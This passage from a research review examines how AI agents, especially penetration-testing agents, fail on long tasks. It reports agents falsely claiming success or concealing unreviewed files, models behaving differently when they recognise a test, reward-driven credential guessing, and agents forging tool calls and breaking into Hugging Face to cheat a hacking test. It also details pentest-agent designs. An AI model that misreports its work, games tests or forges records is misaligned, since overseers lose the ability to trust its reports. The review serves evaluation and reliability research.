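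In one of these tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. The researchers had the network send back a forged success message, and the agent declared the task finished without checking the order's status. A hacking agent can face the same problem without forgery, because a server may acknowledge a request that had no effect.

Models can report the same work differently depending on the context. *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, a 2026 study of progress reports, altered the context in which models continued a task, changing both whether the model could still act and whether the remaining work was its responsibility. False reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent of responses, with increases of between 9 and 88 percentage points in all nine deployments tested. Because both conditions changed at once, the experiment does not show which mattered more.

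*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the recorded state of simulated environments. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, 75.8 per cent of failures among agents that explicitly signalled completion were false successes. This should be compared with the hacking audit's figure of 22 per cent, which is also a share of failed runs, and not with its 48 per cent, which is a share of claims. More reasoning does not necessarily help. On another benchmark, the reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest false-success rate of those tested, at 79 per cent, and it tended to use its written reasoning to justify the claim rather than check it.

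Advani also found that a second model judging the agent's work can be misled by long, complicated sequences of actions and by confident closing language, which the judges took as evidence of completion. In some AppWorld runs, the agent claimed to have finished when it had only read information and changed nothing. A judge needs to see the environment's final state to detect this, because the agent's account can be persuasive even when the task isn't done.

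### What is known about newer models

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 both date from 2025, and agents in December 2026 use much more capable models. A more capable agent will make fewer false claims simply because it fails less often. If a newer agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and falsely claims success in 22 per cent of its failures, as the agents in the audit did, it will make about 4 false claims alongside 80 true ones, so roughly 5 per cent of its claims will be false. It is not known whether newer agents still falsely claim success in 22 per cent of their failures.

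No one appears to have published a false-success rate for attack work by any model released in 2026. The nearest substitute is *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, in which Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested defensive and general review work. They gave twelve models five file-review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had read. The test was lenient, since it counted a file as covered if the agent had seen one line unique to it.

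Agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9 per cent. In 52.8 per cent of those incomplete reviews the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not disclose the gap. Overall, 80.4 per cent of incomplete reviews were misleading in one of these two ways, and the rate ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. Counting only explicit false claims would make Grok-4.6 look like the most honest of the twelve models, because it made them in only 10 per cent of its incomplete reviews, but it left the gap unmentioned in another 66 per cent.

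Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed more, 77 per cent, but their readers at least knew that something remained to be checked.

Dividing the work among several agents did not solve the problem. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate, the agents opened more of the files, but between 83 and 100 per cent of the reviews left incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. This is relevant to hacking systems that assign small jobs to many agents, although reviewing files is a different task from carrying out an attack. The rates are also not typical of all agent work, because the researchers designed the jobs to make thoroughness difficult after finding that simpler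 sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Developers publish some of their own figures in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, describes a test from Anthropic's June 2026 card in which a model had to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 65.2 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in the file reviews, Fable 5 explicitly claimed complete coverage in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs (74 per cent), possibly because a failing test is visible in the record but nothing there draws attention to an unopened file. A good score on one kind of honesty test therefore gives little assurance of a good score on another.

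Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the new model falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than earlier ones did. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding-agent tasks. Those flags also cover other kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't show how often the model falsely claimed success. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that Astra's system card gave "barely any details" about its hallucination test and omitted the number of test items.

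Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic released a more recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of that model's system card, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, signals inside the model linked an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. It might make a measured rate of false claims too low, but the 43 per cent figure alone does not establish that.

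### What training may contribute

After initial training, developers improve a model by rewarding outputs that a human or automated grader rates highly. If the grader sees only the final report, a convincing account of unfinished work can score as high as finished work, and an admission of failure may score lower. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that its earlier model o3 made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

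Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two ways in which training could produce the habit. The grader may be unable to distinguish real work from a good description of it, so the model learns to produce the description. Or the training tasks may be so easy that the model always does the work it reports. Reporting completion and achieving it then earn the same reward, and the difference appears only when the model is given a longer or more tedious job. Giving graders better evidence would help in the first case, while the second calls for training tasks on which the model is likely to fall short.

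OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete file reviews. This suggests that honesty about one kind of failure, such as being unable to do an impossible task, may not carry over to another, such as leaving a long review unfinished. The training may still have helped, but nobody has published results for the same models without it.

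Anthropic found a related fault in its own training. Some tasks presented the model with a login screen but no valid credentials, and rewarded it for guessing its way in. In a later test based on this situation, all of the company's production models tried to guess credentials in every run. Anthropic then judged that about half of its training environments for computer use rewarded such shortcuts or left room for them, and removed those environments from later training runs until it could improve them. A reward that depends only on getting past the login does not favour supported answers over guesses, although guessing a password is not itself a false report, and a penetration tester may be authorised to try it.

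Evidence is mixed on whether agents claim false successes more often on harder tasks. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks, which fits the idea that models claim success when real success becomes hard to achieve. Advani, however, found higher false-success rates on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration. The two results may describe different behaviours, since cheating on a hard task usually takes much more effort than stopping early on an easy one.

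In the hacking audit, the same GPT-5.1 made verification errors in 7 per cent of failed runs in one system and 90 per cent in another, so training cannot be the only cause. But training could undermine the auditors' method of inspecting trajectories. Smyth and colleagues describe METR's findings on an incident in which agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking ability. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their trajectories, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of forged tool calls. A trajectory can expose a false success only if the harness records the tool calls itself and the agent cannot alter the record.

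## Why does an early mistake survive to the end of a long run?

Part of the reason is that a longer run gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and a single error ruins the run, the whole run succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right will complete a 10-step run about 90 per cent of the time, but a 100-step run only about 37 per cent.

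Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the length at which the success rate drops to a chosen level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Steps that succeed | Success over 100 steps | Length at which half of all runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

Cutting an agent's error rate per step from 2 to 1 per cent doubles the length of run it can manage, although the change would be hard to see in a test of single steps.

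Real agents repair some of their errors, which makes long runs more reliable than pⁿ predicts. The formula also treats every step as independent, but an error can affect later steps.

### Errors that agents repair

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 runs in which agents browsed the web, edited documents or moved between desktop applications. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors (52 per cent) without outside help. An agent that errs on 1 per cent of its steps would complete a 100-step run about 37 per cent of the time if it repaired none of its errors, and about 61 per cent of the time if it repaired half.

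Most repairs were quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78. When the annotators could see an agent recognise a mistake that it later repaired, the recognition usually came about one step after the mistake. This suggests that agents mostly repair errors that show up immediately, such as text in the wrong field. A false belief about a target, for example that a real system is a simulation, may produce no visible sign for many steps.

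Agents completed 60 per cent of the runs in which they had repaired every error, 18 per cent of those in which they had repaired some, and 21 per cent of those in which they had repaired none. Partial repair was no better than none, so one unrepaired error may often be enough to make a run fail. The comparison can't prove this, because harder tasks probably lead to both more unrepaired errors and more failures. Some unrepaired errors also do no serious harm, since agents completed some runs without repairing any.

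Some models repair more of their errors than others. On tasks where all three models in the comparison made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 44 per cent of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64 per cent.

### Errors that make later errors more likely

An agent's past errors stay in its prompt, at least until the harness removes them. Developers train language models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, so a history full of errors could make another error more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total.

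The best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. At a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, so the model's accuracy was falling as the run went on.

Sinha and colleagues rewrote models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when every earlier answer was correct, which they attribute to the length of the text. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models coped better with long histories but were still vulnerable to errors in them.

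Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have taught them to solve the task rather than continue a pattern. They also did not see their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped them treat each turn afresh. Many current agents use reasoning models, so the effect may be weaker in them. But a model adding numbers can always recompute the total from a correct list in its prompt, whereas a hacking agent that has recorded a false password can find the mistake only by going back to the tool outputs or the target.

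*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in simulated household tasks, where an agent finds and moves objects. In ordinary runs, the small model Qwen3-8B succeeded 40 per cent of the time when its history contained no failed actions. It succeeded only 7 per cent of the time when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40 per cent of the text. Task difficulty could explain this gap, because hard tasks cause more failed actions.

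They therefore paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages, leaving the simulated room and the number of remaining actions unchanged. In other copies of the same runs, they inserted neutral text of equal length. Three failed actions lowered the success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points, but neutral text lowered it by almost 6. Across all versions of the test, failed actions lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did.

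The effect is real but much smaller than the 33-point gap in ordinary runs, and most of that gap probably has other causes. Deleting one failure from the history helped by 2 to 2.5 points, and deleting two helped by 14 to 20 points. These gains are harder to interpret because deletion also shortens the text, and the runs with two failures to delete were a different group.

A failed attempt may do more damage when an agent restarts the task with that attempt still in its prompt. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) fits a model to this kind of retry and estimates that the error rate per step is about seven times higher than on a clean start. At that ratio, an agent that normally errs on 1 per cent of steps would complete a ten-step task 90 per cent of the time on a clean start, but only 48 per cent of the time on the retry. The fit alone cannot show that the old text causes the extra errors,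 since a hard task is likely to fail on both attempts.

Clearing the history also has a drawback. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that in small models the harm comes from the wording of the failed action, not the error message, so deleting both discards a useful diagnosis.

### Contrary evidence that agents do not use

Errors that decide the outcome often happen near the start. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents that work through a command line, as many hacking agents do. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and two people finalised them. The decisive error had occurred by step 7 in half of the failed runs. Half were past the point of no return by about step 12, and half had shown an outward sign of trouble by about step 16. The full sample, including successful runs, averaged about 35 steps.

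The "point of no return" is the point after which the agent did not recover, though recovery may still have been possible. Even so, a reviewer who waits for a visible problem will often step in too late for the agent to correct itself.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Wang, Wen and colleagues, examines what happened between the error and the failure in 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. The tasks were mostly research questions, with some programming and no hacking, and an AI model, Claude, did all the annotation. In the 88 runs from the larger of the paper's two collections, the error occurred a median of 18 per cent of the way through.

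In 68 of the 95 runs (72 per cent), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88 per cent), no agent acted on it. In 41 of the 60, the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verification agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

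An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31 per cent), but no response removed the mistaken belief or plan that the agents were working from. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the deviation.

Wang, Wen and colleagues' main illustration is the agent described earlier that messaged the wrong colleague and then waited for 81 turns, though its run was not one of the 95. Before sending its question about where to find some code, the agent had renamed its own chat account after the colleague it was supposed to ask. Two of the outputs it received contained evidence of what had gone wrong, but the agent did not act on it. The run ended after 22 minutes with no code copied and the account still under the wrong name. Each of the 81 turns looks reasonable on its own, since waiting makes sense if the question has reached the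 right person.

The finding that no response removed the false state is limited by how the faults were selected. All 95 runs had failed, and the annotator traced each failure back to the earliest fault whose effects reached the end, so a fault that the agents had fully repaired could not qualify. The finding is compatible with Duan and colleagues' result that agents repair about half of their errors. Some of the failed runs did contain repairs. In 11 of the 95, human annotators had earlier marked a step before Claude's starting point as decisive, and in most of these cases the agents later repaired the error at that step. Nobody has measured how often agents ignore contrary evidence across all runs, including successful ones.

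Wang, Wen and colleagues also have not compared Claude's annotations with those of a human following the same rules. The closest check is a comparison with the existing human labels for the 88 runs, which mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The starting point Claude marked was within one step of that label in 59 per cent of cases.

A text search of the larger collection also found failures that arose outside the agents' reasoning. The model provider's content filter stopped 26 of 58 runs by one system, Magentic-One. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A better model would not prevent this kind of fabricated result, because the harness produces it.

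### Poor plans and lost facts in penetration tests

In a penetration test, an agent may need a fact long after finding it. For example, a login found on one machine may be useful only on another. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* sorts 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five systems, by cause. The agent lacked a tool or the knowledge to carry out its plan in 42 per cent of them, and in the rest it had what it needed but planned badly or lost track of what it had found.

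| Cause of failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| **Missing tools or knowledge** | **42%** |
| Missing tool or incorrect command | 26% |
| Misread output or gap in knowledge | 16% |
| **Poor planning or lost state** | **58%** |
| Forgetting information found earlier | 18% |
| Committing too early to one route | 16% |
| Exploring too much or too little before attacking | 12% |
| Completing separate stages but failing to connect them | 12% |

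To test part of this division, the researchers gave PentestGPT, one of the systems, the tool documentation it had lacked. Its completion rate on a set of web challenges rose from 27 to 38 per cent, which supports the view that better tools can fix the failures in the upper half of the table.

Longer attacks fail for different reasons than short ones. The web challenges typically take one to three steps, each a stage of the attack, such as obtaining a login, that may take an agent many actions. Better tools resolved 68 per cent of the failures on these challenges. A successful attack on a simulated company network connects five to ten steps across several machines, and 79 per cent of the failures there persisted whatever tools the agent had. Beyond five steps, the main causes of failure are poor planning and losing track of the attack's state.

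This comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because attacking a company network also requires different skills from attacking a website. Short tasks give an agent less to forget. But the pattern suggests that better tools alone will not make long attacks reliable.

The paper attributes the planning failures to agents' inability to judge how difficult a route is while following it. An agent that cannot tell whether a route needs 3 more steps or 30 has little basis for abandoning it. In one run, an agent obtained scrambled passwords from a database and made 47 failed attempts to recover the originals. The format of one scrambled password pointed to another way in, which the agent never considered. In many of the 95 runs, as in this one, the useful evidence was already in the record of the run.

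### Records kept outside the model

The harness can reduce information loss by maintaining a database, so that a fact survives even if a summary omits it. PentestGPT v2, which the same researchers built in response to their findings, records machines, services, credentials, open sessions and weaknesses. Each entry has a time and a link to the point in the attack where the agent discovered it. At each step, the harness gives the model the entries relevant to its current target, along with short summaries of the other routes.

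This selection also keeps the prompt short. In the researchers' own test, a model's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 78 per cent when its context window was 60 per cent full, and to 61 per cent when it was 80 per cent full.

Linking each fact to its origin can help with invented facts too. Claude judged that recording where facts came from would have been the most direct remedy in 20 of Wang, Wen and colleagues' 95 runs, most of which involved fabrication. A harness could refuse to store any claim without a source. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restarted agent would have followed the same faulty guidance. These judgements are untested, since nobody repeated the runs with the remedies in place.

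*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* includes a direct test of memory. The researchers started with a basic agent running on GPT-5.2 and added the parts of PentestGPT v2 one at a time, with the memory system last.

| Test | Without the memory system | With the memory system |
|---|---|---|
| 104 web challenges | 77% completed | 85% completed |
| 13 practice machines | 11 fully compromised | 12 fully compromised |
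| Simulated company network of 5 machines | 3 compromised | 4 compromised |

The gain on the web challenges is about eight tasks, and the other two gains are one machine each. The memory system also writes the summaries and chooses what the model reads, so the database may not account for the whole improvement.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues use a stricter record in Intentest, the penetration-testing system they compared with VulnBot. Intentest stores its findings in a graph, where a finding is supposed to count as a fact only after the system has verified it by running an action. The agent can pursue a new line of attack only if facts already in the graph support it. The invented password "maple-42" from the practice-server example should not have entered such a graph as a valid credential, because no login with it had succeeded.

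Intentest solved 30 of the 34 capture-the-flag challenges (88.2 per cent), while VulnBot, the best of the five other systems, solved 15 (44.1 per cent). On the 12 hard challenges, Intentest solved 9 (75 per cent) and VulnBot solved 3 (25 per cent). All six systems used the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it or from chance, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

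It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the graph. Intentest and VulnBot also differ in their tools and in how they organise the work, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues say that removing the graph would have meant rebuilding the system. They did switch off a separate component that uses records of past attacks to suggest the next move. Intentest solved the same challenges with or without the suggestions, but with them, successful runs took 33 per cent fewer rounds on medium challenges and 48 per cent fewer on hard ones. The graph and the scheduling software were present in both sets of runs, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

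A record kept outside the model can also preserve a mistake. Facts in Intentest's graph are permanent, even though a password that worked yesterday may not work today. When a job runs out of time, the model summarises the leftover output and adds partial findings to the graph, which could include something it has misread.

The robotics study *SEAR* (2026) shows how much damage a false entry can do. An agent running on Claude Opus had to judge for itself whether a robot had placed an object correctly. In its first session it wrote an automatic test and calibrated it on 16 attempts. Only three of those were failures, and in all three nothing had moved, so the agent had no example of an object that moved but ended up in the wrong place. The test later marked 699 attempts as successes, and 91 per cent of those marks were wrong. Marking a success also ended the attempt, so in 637 cases the robot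 stopped without trying to grasp the object again.

The agent saved the test's result in its memory as a fact, and it carried over into every later session. Nothing in the agent's loop required it to recheck saved lessons. The run succeeded in 4.6 per cent of attempts overall, compared with 15.5 and 23.6 per cent for two runs with the same set-up but without that test. Identical set-ups often produced very different results in this study, so the false entry may not explain the whole gap. A person who checked one of the 699 declared successes at random would have had a 91 per cent chance of finding that it was false.

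## Why do agents repeat failed actions, and what stops them?

Agents often keep acting on a false belief about their target, so one early mistake can lead to dozens of failed attempts. Repetition takes three forms, which have different causes.

| Form | Example | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same command | The agent submits a rejected password again, unchanged | The prompt no longer contains the failure, or the agent ignores it |
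| Same idea in new wording | The agent requests a forbidden page with one tool after another | The agent has committed itself to one line of attack |
| Runaway loop | The harness calls the model again whenever its reply is unusable | The harness has no limit, or its limit does not cover the cycle |

Software can easily recognise an identical command, but an old idea in new wording looks like a new action. A model can also be prone to repeating commands but not ideas, or the reverse. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which covers tests of agents on cybersecurity and other tasks, describes an unnamed model that made the same tool call at least three turns in a row in 12.4 per cent of its samples but rarely got stuck on an idea. Another model's main fault was returning to a plan that had already failed. At turn 71 of one run, it was still repeating that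 it was giving up.

### How often hacking agents repeat mistakes

Yu and colleagues looked for repetition in the 291 failed runs of their 360-run audit. They counted an action, assumption or strategy as a repeated mistake if the agent returned to it after the run had shown it to be wrong. Drift means leaving the right path for irrelevant or unpromising work. After a series of timeouts, for example, one agent began checking its connection and guessing at protocols.

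| Problem | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated a mistake within the run | 194 | 66.7% |
| Drifted from the right path | 163 | 56.0% |
| Both of these | 122 | 41.9% |
| Repeated a mistake from an earlier run of the same task | 104 | 35.7% |

Each run counts once however often the agent repeated itself, so these figures do not show how much of a run repetition consumed.

The clearest case of ignored feedback is the one described earlier, in which EnIGMA, running on GPT-4.1, resubmitted a script edit in the Heartbleed task after being warned not to.

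By Yu and colleagues' counts, agents repeated mistakes in 75 per cent of the runs that drifted and in 56 per cent of those that did not. The researchers call the link between drift and repetition particularly strong, but it seems moderate.

Agents probably repeat failed actions across runs because the same model, given the same instructions, tends to make the same wrong guess. EnIGMA, for example, attacked the same wrong page in its second and third runs of one task. Forgetting is a less likely cause, because the three runs of each task were independent and an agent would normally have had no record of its earlier attempts. A first run has no earlier run to repeat, so the rate among second and third runs was probably higher than 35.7 per cent.

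The rate of repetition within a run depended on both the system and the model:

| System | Failed runs with a repeated mistake, GPT-4.1 | Failed runs with a repeated mistake, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 51.8% | 82.2% |
| PentestAgent | 75.9% | 39.0% |
| EnIGMA | 85.1% | 64.6% |

The stronger model roughly halved the rate in PentestAgent but raised it sharply in PentestGPT, and the audit does not establish why. PentestGPT's result matters for human oversight because a person ran every command without judging it. An operator in that role does nothing to prevent repetition, though one who could object might have pointed out that an idea had already failed.

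*From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave et al., 2025) tested six systems on practice machines and also found agents that repeated completed commands or restarted finished subtasks. It attributes 68 per cent of looping and repetition to instructions with no explicit stop condition, 22 per cent to components that did not share memory, and 10 per cent to a habit of repeating "safe" steps.

These percentages may not apply widely. In the same study's breakdown by system, the "stuck in loop" rate is 50 per cent for AutoAttacker and zero for the other five systems. PentestGPT is among those five, although Yu and colleagues found repeated mistakes in most of its failed runs. The studies used different models and tasks, and getting stuck is a stricter criterion than making the same mistake twice.

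Huang and colleagues also tried two remedies in AutoAttacker. A shared memory raised the share of subtasks it completed from 25.9 to 38.2 per cent, and letting it revise its plan after a failure raised the share to 53.0 per cent. Neither figure measures how often the agent repeated failed actions, so both support the proposed causes only indirectly.

### Lost feedback and ignored feedback

An agent may repeat a command because its prompt no longer contains the earlier result, or because it fails to use a result that is still there. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested the two explanations separately, using 300 histories from runs by a small model, Qwen3-8B. Each history ended just before the model's next action and had two versions, one with the latest tool call and its result and one without them. The model repeated the call in 3.3 per cent of samples when the history included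 this record and in 48.8 per cent when it did not.

Losing the record therefore has a large effect on the next action, but keeping it does not always prevent repeats over a whole run. Qwen3-8B repeated at least one call and got the same result in 29.0 per cent of runs with its full history, and in 57.3 per cent when the harness summarised any history longer than 4,096 tokens. In a quarter of the summarised runs, the agent repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its prompt. Summaries that explicitly listed past actions barely helped, with repeats in 52.0 to 62.7 per cent of runs.

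Current hacking agents can hold far more than 4,096 tokens in context, so they should lose records less often, but more capable models still repeat themselves. With full histories, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated itself least of the three Gemini models tested, but its rate nearly tripled in runs with summarised histories. It failed 48 per cent of the summarised runs that contained a repeat and 12 per cent of the summarised runs without one. Some of that gap may arise because hard tasks cause both repetition and failure.

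Agents can also recognise a failure and still carry on. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer with a search tool, then made the tool return paragraphs belonging to other questions. They asked the models to judge each result in a separate copy of the conversation, so that asking would not affect the run. The models called the failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time.

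Most of the agents kept searching even after five results in a row that they had judged useless. At that point, five of the seven agents answered at most 7 per cent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one. When Zhang and colleagues forced it to answer at the same point, it got 114 right.

Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering, so a mistaken belief that more searching would pay off does not fully explain why it kept searching. Searching for a fact is simpler than attacking a server, but the experiment shows that an agent can correctly recognise a failure without changing what it does next.

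### Commitment to one line of attack

In a penetration test, the agent described earlier that made 47 failed attempts to recover passwords did not need to repeat a command exactly. It could vary the word lists and rules while keeping the idea that recovering the original password was the way in. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* traces this behaviour to agents' inability to judge a route's difficulty, and its PentestGPT v2 calculates a difficulty score for each route:

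difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

All four quantities run from 0 to 1. H is the model's estimate of the steps remaining, relative to the other routes. E is the strength of the evidence for the route, C is the share of the context window in use, and S is the route's success rate so far, adjusted so that a few failures do not reduce it to zero. The system drops a route that still scores above 0.8 after three attempts.

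Suppose the longest available route (H = 1) is supported only by speculation (E = 0.3), the context window is 70 per cent full (C = 0.7), and the route has already failed three times (S = 0.2). The route scores 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.14 + 0.16 = 0.81, so the system drops it. If the window were only half full, the score would be 0.77 and the agent could continue despite the same three failures.

On average across 13 practice machines, the original PentestGPT followed a route for 12.4 steps before changing course and explored 3.2 routes per machine. PentestGPT v2 changed course after 5.1 steps and explored 7.8 routes. In the component-by-component test described earlier, the planner that uses this score raised the completion rate on web challenges from 68 to 77 per cent and the number of compromised machines from 9 to 11.

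The rule can also end useful work. On the one machine that PentestGPT v2 failed to compromise, the way in was a custom game protocol with no public documentation. The agent correctly identified the service, but the planner dropped the route after three failed tests. Unfamiliar and hopeless problems both received high scores. The agent might have failed even with more attempts. The system reconsiders a dropped route if the agent finds new credentials that might open it, but that would not help with an undocumented protocol.

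### Limits that miss the loop

A runaway loop comes from a defect in the harness. An agent with good judgement may never trigger it, but only a change to the software removes it. Hou and colleagues searched for such defects in 6,549 Python projects using IAL-Scan, a program that reads an agent project's source code without running it. The projects were general agent applications, not specifically hacking agents. Manual review confirmed 68 of the scan's 74 warnings, in 47 projects. In the other six cases, the loop had an effective limit that IAL-Scan failed to recognise.

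The 47 projects are about 0.7 per cent of the sample, but the true share is probably higher. Hou and colleagues found seven more defects among the warnings raised by two other methods, and nobody has checked every project by hand. Even in a project with such a defect, some runs may end because the model happens to give the reply that stops the loop.

A limit on an agent's tool calls can fail to stop a loop if the count resets. Suppose one agent writes a report, another reviews it, and the harness restarts the writer after each rejection. The writer may make at most 20 tool calls, but every restart sets its count back to zero, so the cycle of writing and rejection can continue indefinitely. To prevent this, the developer would have to limit the number of rejections or the total number of calls across all restarts.

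A loop that ends only when the model gives a usable reply has no reliable limit either. In an assistant published by NVIDIA, the harness responded to an empty reply by adding a request for "a real output" and calling the model again, with no limit on retries. In another project, the harness kept requesting a plan until the model produced one that the software could read. Of the 68 confirmed defects, 17 were unlimited retries like these, 16 were unlimited tool calls and 14 were unlimited conversations between agents.

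Hou and colleagues exclude repetition that merely makes no progress, because it cannot be detected from source code. The practice-server agent that submitted "maple-42" 33 times had an effective limit of 60 calls, so a scan of the code would correctly find nothing wrong. Whether another login attempt is pointless depends on the server's earlier replies, which exist only while the agent is running, so detecting this kind of repetition requires a check during the run.

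### Three stopping rules on one log

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a limit on steps, a count of repeated actions and a test for progress. They can be tried on an invented log, in which an agent has to retrieve a flag from a small practice network:

| Call | Action | Result | New evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look for services | Finds a web server | Yes |
| 2 | Log in with the supplied password | "Starting up" | Yes |
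| 3 | Same login | "Starting up" | No |
| 4 | Same login | Login works | Yes |
| 5 | Request the records page | "Access denied" | Yes |
| 6–7 | Same request | "Access denied" | No |
| 8–13 | Request the page with other tools and inputs | "Access denied" | No |
| 14 | Read the help page | Records are on a second server | Yes |
| 15 | Start a search of the second server | "Search running" | Yes |
| 16–20 | Check the search | "Search running" | No |
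| 21 | Check the search | Finds the flag's file | Yes |
| 22 | Open the file | Flag | Yes |

New evidence here means a fact not yet in the record, including a different error message. The next table shows each rule applied separately, with the rest of the log unchanged.

| Rule | Useless calls it prevents | Useful calls it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| End the run after 18 calls | None in this log | Calls 19 to 22, which lead to the flag |
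| Refuse a third near-identical call (same tool, target and inputs, ignoring formatting) | Call 7 | Call 4, the login that works, and the later checks on the search |
| Require a new approach after five calls in a row without new evidence | Calls 11 to 13 | Call 21, which shows that the search has finished |

Of these rules, only the cap on calls guarantees that a run ends, but it applies regardless of what the agent is doing. A cap of 30 would have let this run succeed without preventing any of the wasted requests. Counting near-identical calls catches repetition quickly, but it misses calls 8 to 13, where the agent tries the same idea by other means. The evidence test catches those calls, although only after several more failures.

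Developers can avoid blocking some useful retries by comparing results as well as actions. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has an *agent stuck detector* that triggers when the same action has produced the same result four times or an error three times. It would allow the third login, but also one more pointless request for the records page. It also triggers when two actions alternate for six or more cycles, which a check for consecutive repeats would miss.

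Repeated status checks need separate treatment, because they are supposed to return the same answer until the job is done. OpenRouter's *doom loop detection* lets agent developers relax the rule for a tool that repeats harmlessly. By default, two calls count as the same only if every input matches, but developers can choose which inputs to compare. A harness could limit a long search by elapsed time instead of the number of checks.

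The evidence test is harder to build than the other two because it needs a way to decide what counts as new evidence. Output that differs only in its timestamp, for example, contains no new information for the agent. If the model decides, it may count its own speculation as evidence. Yu and colleagues recommend that the harness keep a record, outside the prompt, of what the agent has observed and which assumptions have failed, then compare new results with that record.

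### What the rules achieve and what they cost

Blocking a repeated call does not make an agent choose a better one. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refused identical calls and returned the earlier result. With the blocker, Qwen3-8B still proposed repeat calls in 71.3 per cent of tasks, compared with 69.8 per cent without it, and its success rate stayed at about 25 per cent.

Training reduced repetition much more. Chen and colleagues paired each repeated call with the first different, non-repeating action that the agent took later in the same run, and trained the model to prefer the later action. The share of runs with a repeat fell from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent, and the average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than 5. Qwen3-8B's success rate hardly changed, so most of the repetition had wasted steps without causing its failures. The larger Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 37.7 to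 44.8 per cent.

A stopping rule works more reliably when the harness enforces it than when the prompt states it. When Zhang and colleagues used the prompt to tell agents to answer after five useless results in a row, only two of the four openly available models followed the rule, and only in part. When the harness enforced the rule by removing every action except answering, success rates rose for every model tested. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 50 to 60 per cent, averaged over conditions in which the search tool worked, failed or recovered.

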